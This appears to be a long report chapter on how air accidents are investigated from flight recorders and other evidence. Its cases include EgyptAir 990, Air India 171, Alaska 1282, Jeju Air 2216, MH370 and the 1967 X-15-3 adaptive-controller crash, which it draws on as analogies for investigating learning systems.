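The impact test would amount to stopping from about 780 km/h in less than a hundredth of a second if the deceleration stayed at its peak throughout. The slow fire test exists because magnetic tape that had passed the short, hot test often failed in longer, cooler fires. *Anatomy of a Flight Recorder* (2023), a summary by the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, gives the 60-minute figure and lists an underwater beacon that transmits for 90 days. Some older specifications give 30 minutes for the fire and 30 days for the beacon.

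### Putting the evidence together

Both recorders are required to keep only relative time, so investigators have to line them up with each other and with the clock on the ground. When a pilot presses the radio button, the data recorder logs it, the voice recorder stores the words, and air traffic control tapes them with a time code. Investigators slide the records past each other until the transmissions match. For radar they compare altitudes instead. Joseph Gregor, in the same NTSB journal as Grossi, describes a mathematical method called cross-correlation. In its basic form it computes

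C(τ) = Σ a(t) · b(t + τ),

where a is the data recorder's on-off record of the radio button, b is the same record worked out from the sound, and τ is the time shift. The best alignment is the shift that makes C largest.

Investigators can then feed the recorded control inputs into a computer model of the aircraft and compare the simulated flight with the recorded one. If the two agree, the aircraft was probably responding normally. A mismatch suggests that the model is missing something, such as a gust or a jammed control surface. Because this method takes the pilot's actions as given, it can't predict what the pilot would have done if an instrument had shown something else.

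Parts from the wreck can supply data that the recorders lack. A Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand in 1991, and fire destroyed its flight data recording. Grossi describes how investigators removed memory chips from the damaged engine controllers and mounted them on an identical laboratory unit. The chips held fault messages from the last 390 hours of operation, and the messages from the left engine's controller concerned the thrust reverser that had deployed in flight. This method worked because the stored values mean the same thing in any controller of that type. Weights that work properly only with the electrical quirks of their original chip would not keep their meaning in another.

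Other aircraft of the same type can also help investigators. In the 737 cases, they got an important lead in 1996 when a third aircraft, Eastwind Airlines flight 517, rolled without warning but landed safely. They could interview its pilots and test its rudder parts. The NTSB eventually concluded that in all three cases a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder the opposite way from the pilots' commands. The third aircraft was useful because it shared a design fault with the other two. A similar machine would be less useful for investigating a fault that only one machine had learned.

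### Annex 13 and the protection of cockpit sound

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigating air accidents. The sole objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents. Investigators do not assign blame or liability, and countries must keep the investigation separate from any court case or disciplinary proceeding that does. The country where the accident happened normally leads. It has to protect the wreckage and photograph or otherwise preserve evidence that might disappear. Countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, or where its operator is based, can take part and comment on the draft report.

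Annex 13 also restricts the use of voice recordings, transcripts, witness statements and medical records. A country may release them for purposes other than the investigation only if a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and future ones. The reasoning is that people say less if their words may be used against them. Pilots' groups raised the same worry about 25-hour recording, and some commenters told the FAA that crews might censor themselves, which could cause accidents. The FAA can't use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, but it has no power over what an airline does with its own recorders.

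US law goes further and forbids the NTSB from releasing any cockpit audio. Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the ban to the crash of Delta flight 1141 in 1988. Before take-off, the crew joked about the dating habits of flight attendants and about getting this on the recorder in case they crashed. They then took off without properly setting the wing flaps. The released audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and Congress passed the law. The public now gets a written transcript prepared by a committee.

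In May 2026 this arrangement failed in a way that nobody at the NTSB seems to have expected. UPS flight 2976 had crashed after take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, the previous November, killing 15 people, including its three pilots. Investigators couldn't identify a high-pitched ringing on the voice recording, so they made spectrograms, which are pictures of how strong each frequency is over time, and published them in the docket. Scott Manley, an engineer who makes videos about spaceflight and aviation, pointed out online that people could probably turn the pictures back into sound. John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and knew nothing about audio, did it in about ten minutes with an AI coding tool. He kept the result to himself, but others published theirs.

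A spectrogram leaves out phase, which is where each frequency is in its cycle at a given moment. But it is made from short, overlapping slices of sound, and the strengths of the frequencies in neighbouring slices limit which phases are possible. Programs have long been able to search for a sound whose spectrogram matches a given picture. McElhone said the AI had only used existing tools, and that writing the code by hand would have taken much longer.

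The NTSB temporarily closed its public dockets for thousands of investigations. By 30 May it had reopened most, with 41 still under review, but it had not identified the ringing. Its chair called posts using the rebuilt audio "manipulated", and the audio is certainly an approximation. Even so, Manley thought the crew sounded calmer than he had imagined from the transcript. If he is right, a transcript loses evidence about a pilot's state of mind that an investigator can hear in the original recording.

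### The pilot as a learner without a snapshot

In the notation used earlier, the recorders preserve much of x, the information that reached the pilot, and much of y, the pilot's actions and words, but nothing of w. An autopsy may reveal a stroke or a drug, but nobody can read a memory or an intention from a dead brain. The record of x is also incomplete, because a data recorder may show that a warning light came on but not whether anyone looked at it.

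A cockpit camera would fill some of these gaps. NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* argues that cockpit video would have helped explain crews' actions in crashes in Texas, Indonesia and Ethiopia. The FAA has not required it, citing concerns that include privacy, security and cost. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Specification for Crash Protected Airborne Recorder Systems* (2023), an industry standard, now covers recording what the cockpit screens displayed and how the crew operated switches. But the FAA's *Investigative Technologies final report* advises the agency to keep using the previous edition because ICAO has not adopted the new one.

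Investigators use general knowledge of people to make up for some of what they can't observe about the pilot. They know roughly how long people take to react, how fatigue affects them, and what habits pilots learn in training. They can also test other pilots in a simulator, who are reasonably good surrogates for anything that most pilots have in common. No comparable knowledge exists for an unfamiliar physical learner.

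Investigators can establish a great deal with these resources. When a Germanwings Airbus flew into the French Alps in March 2015, killing 150 people, the voice recording captured the captain trying to get back into the cockpit and the co-pilot breathing but not answering. The flight data showed that someone had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, and that the co-pilot had briefly selected 100 feet several times while alone in the cockpit during the previous flight that morning. Medical records documented his mental illness. French investigators concluded that he had acted deliberately. Without the voice recording, a source told AIN (2015), an aviation news service, people would probably still be guessing whether the pilots had been incapacitated or terrorists had taken over. The co-pilot's actions on the earlier flight and his medical history also make an accident or a sudden illness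 very hard to believe.

The record can also explain ordinary misjudgments. Free Press Journal's *What Led to 2024 Mumbai Airport Runway Incursion?* describes the official report on a near-collision in June 2024. A controller cleared an Air India aircraft to take off when an IndiGo flight was 35 seconds from landing, although the minimum was 65. The IndiGo crew saw the other aircraft, asked the controller whether to continue, and touched down as the Air India aircraft lifted off about 465 metres ahead. The report attributes this to "plan continuation bias", the tendency to stick to a plan when conditions change, and to the crew's excessive trust in the controller. Those explanations fit the timings and the radio call, but the bias is an inference from what people did, and the crew's trust in the controller might account for the landing by itself.

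### EgyptAir 990

On 31 October 1999, a Boeing 767 flying as EgyptAir flight 990 from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit, and a relief first officer was at the controls. According to the recorders, the autopilot disconnected, the throttles went to idle, and the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose, pushed the aircraft into a dive. The first officer repeated the phrase "I rely on God". The captain came back and asked what was happening. The left and right elevators then moved in opposite directions, which could happen if one pilot pulled back on the controls while the other pushed forward. Somebody shut off the fuel to the engines.

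The NTSB looked for a mechanical explanation by simulating failures of the elevator system and testing parts on the ground. It found no failure that matched the recorded movements, and pilots could recover from the simulated failures. In its 2002 report, the NTSB attributed the crash to the first officer's control inputs but said it had not determined the reason for them. Egypt's civil aviation authority disagreed, arguing that a fault in the right elevator's actuators could have started the dive. It also objected to treating a common religious expression as evidence of suicide.

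That dispute mixes two questions. The first is whether the pilot or a mechanical failure moved the elevators. Tests can help answer that, and the NTSB's case on it is fairly strong. The second is why the pilot would have done it, which depends on what was in his mind. Both agencies had the same few words to interpret, and an investigator can learn little about a particular speaker's purpose from a phrase that many Egyptians use every day.

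### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 a Boeing 787 flying as Air India flight 171 crashed about half a minute after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published a preliminary report a month later. Around three seconds after lift-off, the switches controlling fuel to the two engines went from "run" to "cutoff", about one second apart. According to the report, quoted in TRT World's *Investigation reveals Air India jet's engines lost fuel just before crashing*, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't.

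Both switches were back at "run" within 14 seconds. One engine started to recover, but the recording ended 29 seconds after the fuel was first cut. Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* lists the causes that the preliminary evidence excludes, including bad weather, birds, wrong flap settings and contaminated fuel. Pilots may turn an engine's fuel off and on again to restart it after a failure, but both engines were working normally until the cutoff, which rules out that explanation.

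If the recorder sampled each switch once a second, the one-second gap between the two movements could really have been anything from almost zero to almost two seconds. One sweep of a hand or sleeve might account for both movements if the gap was very short, but two separate actions look more likely if it was close to two seconds.

To move the switches, a pilot must lift them over a lock meant to prevent accidental movement. AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* cites a 2018 FAA bulletin warning that the lock could disengage on some Boeing switches. Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections because they were advisory. But according to IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026), the government told Parliament in July 2026 that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the locking mechanism. The complete thrust control module was still being examined in Seattle. The finding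 about the lock makes a fault there less likely, and the other possible causes are a fault elsewhere, a slip or a deliberate act.

An electrical fault would have to produce the signals of two switches moving and then moving back. That seems unlikely, though a recorder logs an electrical signal, not the lever's physical movement. According to Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*, the Federation of Indian Pilots asked investigators on 30 November to examine a serious electrical failure on the same aircraft in January 2022 before drawing conclusions. The federation does not say that the failure caused the crash.

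In February the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera reported that the final report would attribute the crash to an "almost certainly" intentional act by one of the pilots, with the captain as the main suspect. Hindustan Times' *AI 171 pilot 'intentionally shut fuel switches'* summarises the evidence from the newspaper's unnamed sources. They said that investigators had cleaned up the cockpit audio in Washington and worked out which pilot moved the switches, and that American experts using a simulator had found no failure that shut down both engines. They also said the first officer's control column was in position to climb, while the captain's stayed still. Indian officials did not respond to questions about the story, and pilots' associations and the captain's family have objected to what they see as an attempt to blame him.

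If the account is accurate, it is much better evidence of who moved the switches than of why. Its detail about the control columns is also odd, because a linkage normally makes the 787's two columns move together. The sources say the audio ruled out a mistake but don't explain how. Such mistakes do happen. In 1987 the captain of a Delta Boeing 767 leaving Los Angeles shut off both engines while reaching for a different control. The crew restarted them in time, so he could say what he had meant to do.

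The denial on the Air India recording doesn't help much either, because a pilot who made an unconscious slip would probably deny it, and so might one who acted on purpose. Hindustan Times takes the exchange as a sign that the cutoff may have been unintentional, but a remark that is about equally likely under both explanations should hardly change anyone's view of which is true. The Germanwings inquiry also had evidence from the earlier flight and the medical files. Indian investigators have published nothing comparable about either pilot.

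Prokerala's *AI-171 probe in final stage, report being finalised under international rules* (2026) reports that India's Supreme Court, which is hearing petitions for an independent inquiry, decided to wait for the official findings. Deccan Chronicle's *Ahmedabad Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026) says the government told the court on 18 November that the investigation was almost over. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* adds that no date has been set for the final report. The practical response will depend on the reason, if any, that the report gives. A redesigned switch guard might prevent a slip, but it would not stop a pilot who meant to cut the fuel.

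## Air accidents with missing recordings

Investigators of EgyptAir 990 and Air India 171 had recordings but disagreed about them. In other accidents, the recorder kept running after landing and recorded over the crucial minutes, stopped when the power failed, or was lost with an aircraft that has not been found.

### Alaska Airlines 1282

On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug (a panel that fills an unused emergency exit) blew out of the left side of the cabin. The cabin lost pressure at 17:12:33, and the pilots landed 14 minutes later. Eight people were slightly hurt.

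The voice recorder on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 was undamaged, but it had recorded over the sound of the door plug blowing out. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the recorder ran whenever the aircraft had power, as designed, and kept the latest two hours. The airline's manual required crews to pull the recorder's circuit breaker after an accident, but nobody did so in time. The remaining recording began at 18:31, more than an hour after the landing. If the recorder held exactly two hours, pulling the breaker by about 19:12 would have saved the sound of the blowout.

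Without the audio, the NTSB couldn't fully explain why the pilots and flight attendants had trouble communicating. The captain could hear flight attendants talking about a hole in the cabin but couldn't get them to answer him, and the attendant at the front tried repeatedly to reach the pilots. The roar of air accounts for some of the trouble, but the NTSB couldn't tell whether anything else contributed, so it couldn't say whether the remedy was better equipment, procedures or training.

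Even without the audio, investigators worked out why the pilots heard a squeal that drowned out everything else when they took off their oxygen masks and put their headsets back on. On this model, the microphone in the mask stays live until someone closes the mask's box and presses a reset switch, which the pilots had not done. Three of the airline's simulator instructors didn't know about the switch either.

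Investigators could explain the blowout itself from metal parts and flight data. The bolt holes in the recovered plug had none of the damage that bolts would have caused as the plug tore loose, so the four bolts meant to hold it down were already missing. In place of the recovered plug, investigators tested the one on the other side of the cabin, which nobody appeared to have opened since the factory installed it. With its bolts removed, that plug stayed in place until two people pulled it upwards with an estimated force of more than 150 pounds.

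That result helps explain how the aircraft made about 150 flights without the bolts, but it makes the final failure harder to explain. The airline's quick access recorder, an unprotected unit for routine monitoring, held vertical accelerations from the last nine flights. Boeing used them to calculate that the aircraft's motion had at times reduced the effective weight of the 63-pound plug to about 25 pounds. The NTSB concluded that the plug had moved up by fractions of an inch over many flights until it cleared its stops.

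A missing removal record hampered the inquiry more than the missing audio did. Boeing workers had opened the door plug in the factory so that others could repair rivets. Company rules required a record of the removal, but nobody made one, and none of the door team on duty said they knew who had opened the plug. The NTSB also planned to survey Boeing's staff about safety culture, but a seven-week strike intervened. By December 2024 the agency judged that the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023, when the aircraft was in production. A physical learner might likewise change before investigators could examine it.

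Of the 22 investigations since October 2018 that the NTSB lists as harmed by overwritten recordings, ten involved runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. Recordings of near misses are especially likely to be overwritten, because the aircraft still works and its crew may fly on. In 2002 the NTSB asked the FAA to require operators to switch off the recorder after such events, by hand or automatically. The FAA issued advice instead, and in 2025 the NTSB again asked for a requirement. Alaska Airlines now makes dispatchers and maintenance controllers, as well as pilots, responsible for saving the recording.

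One of the newer 25-hour recorders would have preserved the recording of this flight, though even these overwrite old recordings if the aircraft stays in service long enough. If the recorder stopped automatically, a shaken crew would not have to remember to pull a circuit breaker. But its designers would have to make sure it stopped only after the emergency was over, because a recorder that stops too early can lose even more.

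### Jeju Air 2216

On 29 December 2024, Jeju Air flight 2216, a Boeing 737-800 from Bangkok, hit birds while approaching Muan in South Korea. It landed with its wheels up, slid off the runway and struck an embankment that held a navigation antenna. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. Both flight recorders had stopped about four minutes before the impact, according to a US analysis reported in ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash failed to record*.

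South Korean investigators aligned the two recordings with the control tower's, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Jeju Hanggong Chamsa' Passenger Plane's Black Box Stopped*. The later times below come from *Пассажирский самолет столкнулся с птицами при посадке*, in the Kazakh news outlet Мой ГОРОД.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:54:43 | Crew contacts the tower, which clears the aircraft to land |
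| 8:57:50 | Tower warns of birds |
| 8:58:11 | Pilots discuss a flock below them, then abandon the landing |
| 8:58:45 | Pilots shut down the left engine |
| 8:58:50 | Both recorders stop, at a height of about 152 metres |
| 8:58:56 | Crew radios a mayday call |
| About 9:02 | Aircraft touches down on its belly, 1.2 km along the runway |
| 9:02:57 | Aircraft hits the embankment |

The most likely reason for the gap is a loss of electrical power. According to AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash*, the aircraft's automatic position broadcasts stopped at the same time. The recorders also stopped only five seconds after the pilots shut down the left engine, and each engine on a 737 drives a generator. But either generator can normally supply the recorders, so the right one must also have failed or not taken over. This is plausible because the right engine was giving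 off flames and black smoke. According to SBS's *Duck DNA reportedly found in engine of Jeju Air plane after crash*, the preliminary report did not explain the gap, and investigators do not appear to have published a final report by early December 2026.

Investigators turned to air traffic control records, video and wreckage to cover the last four minutes of the flight, according to Yeni Safak's *Black boxes of South Korean plane stopped recording before crash*. After the recorders stopped, the pilots radioed a mayday call and asked to land from the opposite direction. The wreckage showed that birds had entered both engines, which contained DNA from Baikal teal, a migratory duck.

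Investigators could only estimate the aircraft's final speeds. *Jeju Air jet in deadly crash* (Paik, 2026) gives about 374 km/h at touchdown, 280 km/h just before the embankment and 232 km/h at impact, and, from video, about 30 seconds between touchdown and impact. Even at a constant 280 km/h, an aircraft would cover 2.3 km in 30 seconds, but the embankment was less than 1.9 km from the reported touchdown point, roughly 250 metres beyond the end of the 2.8 km runway. At least one of these figures must be wrong, and a working flight data recorder would probably have shown which.

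Engineers could study the embankment without the missing data. Simulations done for the investigators showed that without the antenna structure the aircraft would have slid to a stop and nobody would have died. In August 2026 police sought the indictment of seven transport ministry officials over the crash, according to 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026). But a simulation of the slide can't explain why the aircraft landed with its wheels up. The wreck may show the position of the landing gear lever, but not whether the pilots forgot it, ran out of time or chose not to lower the wheels, and there is no recording of what they said to each other in those four minutes.

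A recorder with its own power supply could have captured that conversation. US rules require such a supply on airliners built since April 2010. The supply must switch on automatically when other power fails and run the voice recorder and the cockpit microphone for about ten minutes, more than twice the length of the Jeju gap. The Jeju aircraft was built in 2009, so the requirement would not have applied even if the aircraft had been subject to US rules.

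The US rule doesn't require backup power for the flight data recorder. That recorder depends on sensors and computers throughout the aircraft, so a battery for the recorder alone would preserve little data. In an accident like Jeju Air's, the required backup would save the pilots' words but not the engine readings.

### Malaysia Airlines 370

Malaysia Airlines flight 370, a Boeing 777 with 239 people on board, disappeared on the way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing on 8 March 2014. According to the ATSB's *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017), the aircraft's systems stopped reporting its position 38 minutes into the flight. Radar last located it near the northern tip of Sumatra, at 18:22 Universal Time on 7 March. It flew for about six more hours, which investigators know mainly because its satellite terminal kept responding to routine checks.

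Ashton, Shuster Bruce and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Search for MH370* how their company, the satellite operator Inmarsat, used the replies from the aircraft's satellite terminal. If a terminal had sent nothing for an hour, the ground station in Perth sent a message to check whether it was still connected, and the terminal replied. The reply contained no position, because one satellite beam covered the whole region and the network didn't need the aircraft's location. But the ground station logged each reply's arrival time and frequency. Inmarsat had begun storing the arrival times only after Air France flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic in 2009.

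The time gives a distance. A signal travels from Perth to the satellite and on to the aircraft, and the reply returns the same way. If T is the logged timing value, b a fixed correction for delays in the equipment, c the speed of light and p the distance from the satellite to Perth, the distance from the satellite to the aircraft is

d = c · (T − b) / 2 − p.

Inmarsat calculated b from 17 messages that the terminal had exchanged before take-off, when the aircraft's position was known. At 00:11, near the end of the flight, T was 18,040 microseconds. With b at −495,679 microseconds, the round trip took about 0.514 seconds and covered 154,000 km. Half of that is 77,000 km, and subtracting the 39,200 km between the satellite and Perth leaves about 37,800 km between the satellite and the aircraft.

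All the places at that distance from the satellite form a ring on the Earth's surface. Each reply gave another ring, and Inmarsat cut the rings down to arcs by excluding places the aircraft couldn't have reached. The distances were accurate to within about 9 km in the ground tests. But the arcs ran both north towards Kazakhstan and south into the Indian Ocean, and the timing alone couldn't show which way the aircraft had gone.

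The frequency could distinguish the southern route from the northern one because of the Doppler effect, which raises a signal's frequency when its source and receiver approach each other and lowers it when they separate. The terminal adjusted its transmissions to cancel the effect of the aircraft's own motion, but its calculation used a fixed satellite position above the equator. The satellite drifted north and south each day, and for most of the remaining flight it was moving south. It was therefore approaching an aircraft on the southern route, which raised the frequency, and would have been moving away from one on the northern route.

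Inmarsat assumed a route, calculated the frequency offset that the route would have produced, and compared it with the logged offset. The calculation for one southern route at 00:11 looks like this.

| Contribution to the frequency offset | Hertz |
|---|---|
| Aircraft's motion | −702 |
| Terminal's correction for that motion | +691 |
| Satellite's motion relative to the aircraft | +50 |
| Satellite's motion relative to Perth | +101 |
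| Satellite temperature and ground station correction | −38 |
| Fixed errors in the aircraft's and satellite's oscillators | +150 |
| Predicted total | 252 |
| Measured | 252 |

Some of these terms depended on how particular equipment behaved. The satellite passed through the Earth's shadow during the flight, and the cold shifted its frequency. The Perth station's correction system couldn't handle a site south of the equator, so its operators had configured it with a northern latitude. As a result, it corrected by the wrong amount. Inmarsat could measure both effects because the satellite and the ground station were still working and a steady reference signal had passed through them that night.

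Inmarsat also tested the method on aircraft whose positions it knew, including a flight to Amsterdam that was in the air at the same time. Predictions and measurements agreed to within 7 hertz. A 7-hertz error in a single reading corresponds to about 28 degrees of heading or 9 degrees of latitude (about 1,000 km) either way. Investigators therefore knew the final arc well but not where along it the aircraft had ended up. Inmarsat's example route ended at 34.7° south, but Ashton and colleagues say it is no more valid than many others. To narrow the range, investigators had to make assumptions about how the aircraft had flown.

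The terminal reconnected at 00:19, probably after its power had failed and come back, which may mean the fuel had run out. Its first message was 74 hertz lower in frequency than expected for level flight on the example route. Official investigators interpreted the last two messages as signs of a steep, uncontrolled dive. Lyne (2024), in *Final two MH370 communications suggest controlled eastward descent*, argues that they fit a pilot bringing the aircraft down. Inmarsat's engineers had advised against using the second message's frequency, since readings just after a terminal reconnects are unreliable. The case for a dive is stronger if later analysts properly corrected for this unreliability.

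Debris that washed up on Indian Ocean islands and the African coast in 2015 and 2016 provided independent evidence. The ATSB concluded from it that the aircraft was not configured for a controlled landing on water, which counts against Lyne's interpretation, at least if the pilot meant to ditch in the usual way. The Rakyat Post's *12 Years Since MH370 Disappeared, Here's The Search Update So Far* (2026) reports more than 30 suspected pieces, with three wing fragments confirmed. The ATSB combined oceanographers' models of debris drift with the satellite data and the areas already searched to identify a zone of less than 25,000 square kilometres.

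By then, search teams had scanned more than 120,000 square kilometres of seabed and found four shipwrecks but no aircraft. The marine robotics company Ocean Infinity has mapped another 140,000 square kilometres since 2018 (Malay Mail, *Ocean Infinity ends latest MH370 hunt after 151 days at sea*, 2026). The company resumed its search on 6 December 2026, with 60 days of searching planned across about 7,400 square kilometres (Gartland, *Malaysia confirms resumption of Ocean Infinity search for MH370*, 2026).

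Malaysia's 2018 report on Flight MH370 found that someone had probably steered the aircraft off course deliberately, but it couldn't establish who. Finding the voice recorder might not settle that, because it kept only two hours of sound and the aircraft flew for nearly seven hours after contact ended. If the recorder ran until the end of the flight, it recorded over the turn, as the one on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 recorded over the blowout. The flight data recorder, which kept 25 hours of data, would be more likely to help.

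Inmarsat has since begun checking every 15 minutes instead of every hour. ICAO's standards now call for airlines to track large airliners at least every 15 minutes over oceans where air traffic control doesn't already do so. At the speed in Inmarsat's example, an aircraft covers about 200 km in that time. Airliners over 27,000 kilograms that received their first airworthiness certificate in 2024 or later must also transmit their position automatically at least once a minute when in distress, even if they lose electrical power. Typical triggers include an extreme attitude or the loss of all engines. An aircraft flying steadily off course, as MH370 apparently did, might not trigger the transmissions until its fuel ran out, but even then they would show searchers where to look.

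Knowing where the aircraft was would not explain why it was there. ICAO therefore also requires some new airliners to make their recorder data recoverable without a long search, either by transmitting it or by ejecting a floating recorder. The requirement applies only to designs whose makers sought certification in or after January 2021, so it exempts the 737s and 777s already in service.

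## The X-15-3 crash of 1967: an adaptive controller destroyed in flight

In the airline accidents, only the pilots kept learning. The X-15-3, one of three X-15 rocket planes flown by NASA and the US Air Force, also had a flight controller, the Honeywell MH-96, that adjusted itself throughout every flight. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke apart over the California desert, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams, and destroying the controller. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The crash is the nearest known precedent for the loss of a physical learner, although the controller's learned state consisted of three numbers.

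### How the MH-96 set its gains

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet (14 km), and the X-15's rocket could then take it above 350,000 feet. The air there is too thin for a rudder or tail surface to have much effect, so small thrusters had to turn the aircraft. On the way down the tail surfaces quickly became effective again, so a controller tuned for one part of the flight might work badly in another.

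A controller of this kind measures how fast the aircraft is rotating and moves the tail in proportion to the error. In simplified form,

tail deflection = K × (desired rotation rate − measured rotation rate).

K is the gain, in degrees of deflection for each degree per second of error. The MH-96 had separate gains for pitch, roll and yaw. If K is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly. If K is too high, successive corrections overshoot in opposite directions, so the system oscillates. The critical gain is the gain at which oscillation begins.

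The effect of a correction depends on K multiplied by the tail's effectiveness. The critical gain is therefore high in thin air and low in thick air, and a controller that stays close to it makes the aircraft respond in much the same way at any height. Honeywell's engineers used this to avoid measuring the air. The MH-96 was designed to raise each gain until a faint oscillation appeared, then hold the gain at that level.

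Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a NASA paper from 1970, describe the circuit that did this. A filter passed only signals near the frequency at which the tail's control loop would naturally oscillate. The circuit converted the strength of those signals into a steady voltage and compared it with a fixed reference. Motors then lowered the gain if the oscillation was too strong and raised it if it was too weak. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write the comparison as

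y = |G·δ| − k,

where δ is the controller's output, G is the filter and k is the threshold. A positive y lowers the gain. In the notation used earlier, the three gains are the weights w, and this circuit is the update rule g.

Two kinds of signal could push a gain the wrong way. Turbulence, vibration, stick movements and electrical noise all contained some of the frequency that the filter passed, so they lowered the gain unnecessarily. A very large, slow signal saturated the circuit and hid the oscillation, so the gain rose past its critical value. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes two flights on which this happened and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control had used up all their movement, leaving none for roll.

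Pilots rated the adaptive controller about the same as the fixed-gain controllers in the other two X-15s for most of a flight, and better in thin air and during re-entry. But in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15*, Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025) describe it as engineered to operate at the cusp of instability, and say that it often produced self-sustaining oscillations, known as limit cycles, in flight.

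The gains also controlled the automatic thrusters. Because a high gain normally meant thin air, the MH-96 switched the thrusters on when the average gain rose to 90 percent of its maximum and off when it fell to 60 percent. Anything that wrongly lowered the gains could therefore turn off the thrusters.

### The flight of 15 November

The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, who studied the pilot and ground crew for NASA's 2014 review of the crash.

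| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | B-52 releases the X-15 |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing; noise appears in every telemetry channel |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40 | Adams starts rocking the wings for an experiment, banks further than planned, and the nose begins drifting right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers, which he soon resets |
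| 10:32:51 | Ground controller reports the top of the climb, at about 261,000 feet |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the thrusters |
| 10:33:53 | Electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | Aircraft comes out of the spin after three turns, into an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | Tail surfaces begin oscillating at their top speed, 26 degrees per second |
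| 10:34:54 | Aircraft begins to break up |

Barshi and colleagues also say the largest pieces hit the ground at 10:34:58. That can't be right if the aircraft broke up at around 60,000 feet, as Thompson and Welsh report. The pieces would have had to fall at more than twice the X-15's record speed to cover that distance in four seconds.

Thompson and Welsh explain that while the arcing lasted, electrical noise repeatedly drove the gains below their critical values. This would hardly have mattered in thick air, where even the minimum gains gave acceptable handling. Near the top of the climb, it kept the automatic thrusters off except for brief periods. Adams had no indicator of this, and by bad luck the thrusters had just come back on each time he was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded normally.

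After switching to the manual thrusters, Adams apparently misread his attitude display and kept turning the nose away from the direction of flight. The automatic thrusters would have resisted the turn if they had been on. At about 240,000 feet, the aircraft was travelling sideways and began to spin.

During the spin the gains became too high. Adams's large control inputs and the rapid rotation masked the signals that normally lowered them, and all three reached their maximum. After the aircraft came out of the spin at around 120,000 feet, the pitch gain stayed high when it should have fallen as the air thickened. The tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed, so each complete cycle took about a second and a half. A surface already moving as fast as it can lags behind its commands, and a late correction may strengthen an oscillation instead of damping it. The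 pitching soon put more force on the aircraft than its structure could bear.

### The evidence that was left

The best evidence was the telemetry, the measurements that the aircraft radioed to the ground, which included the gains themselves. Thompson and Welsh published the pitch gain against time, and Barshi and colleagues show all three gains as percentages of their maximum. Investigators could therefore follow w as the failure developed, whereas in most of the accidents this report has covered, nobody had a record of it.

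They needed that record because an adaptive controller can mask faults. According to NASA, eight electronic components failed during the MH-96's 65 flights without affecting its performance, and only maintenance technicians noticed. The controller had duplicate channels, and if one failed, the other could raise its gain to compensate. Engineers also fitted a distorted tail panel, and on another occasion coated one panel until it was an inch thicker than the opposite one. Neither change affected how the aircraft handled. An investigator who recorded only the aircraft's motion might miss all of these problems.

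The telemetry was noisy for nearly three minutes, covering most of the time when the trouble was developing. Investigators could still tell faulty readings from real changes in the flight by checking them against ground radar, whose altitude and speed figures differed from the aircraft's from the moment the arcing began. Radio recordings captured what Adams knew and what the ground told him. The ground controller assured him that he was a little high but in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

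A record of changes to the aircraft helped investigators identify the source of the noise. Capasso's *X-15 Operations Flight Report* (1967), finished 12 days after the crash, listed what engineers had changed since the previous flight. They had made a moving probe in the right wingtip operational, but they had also replaced the engine and the inertial platform, which supplied the aircraft's own speed and position data. The list gave investigators several possible sources but wasn't enough to identify the right one. In 1970 Thompson and Welsh said that the noise "probably" came from an experiment in a wing pod. In 2014 Barshi and colleagues attributed it specifically to the probe's motor and criticised NASA's management for not requiring environmental tests of such equipment before flight.

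Search parties looked in the desert for wreckage and for the cockpit camera's film, which might show what Adams saw on his instruments. They found the camera without its film cassette, which a later search recovered two weeks after the crash. The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017) reports that searchers recovered the canopy in 1967 and that two enthusiasts, Peter Merlin and Tony Moore, recovered more parts in 1992. The published analyses take the controller's gains from the telemetry, so they don't depend on what was left of the controller.

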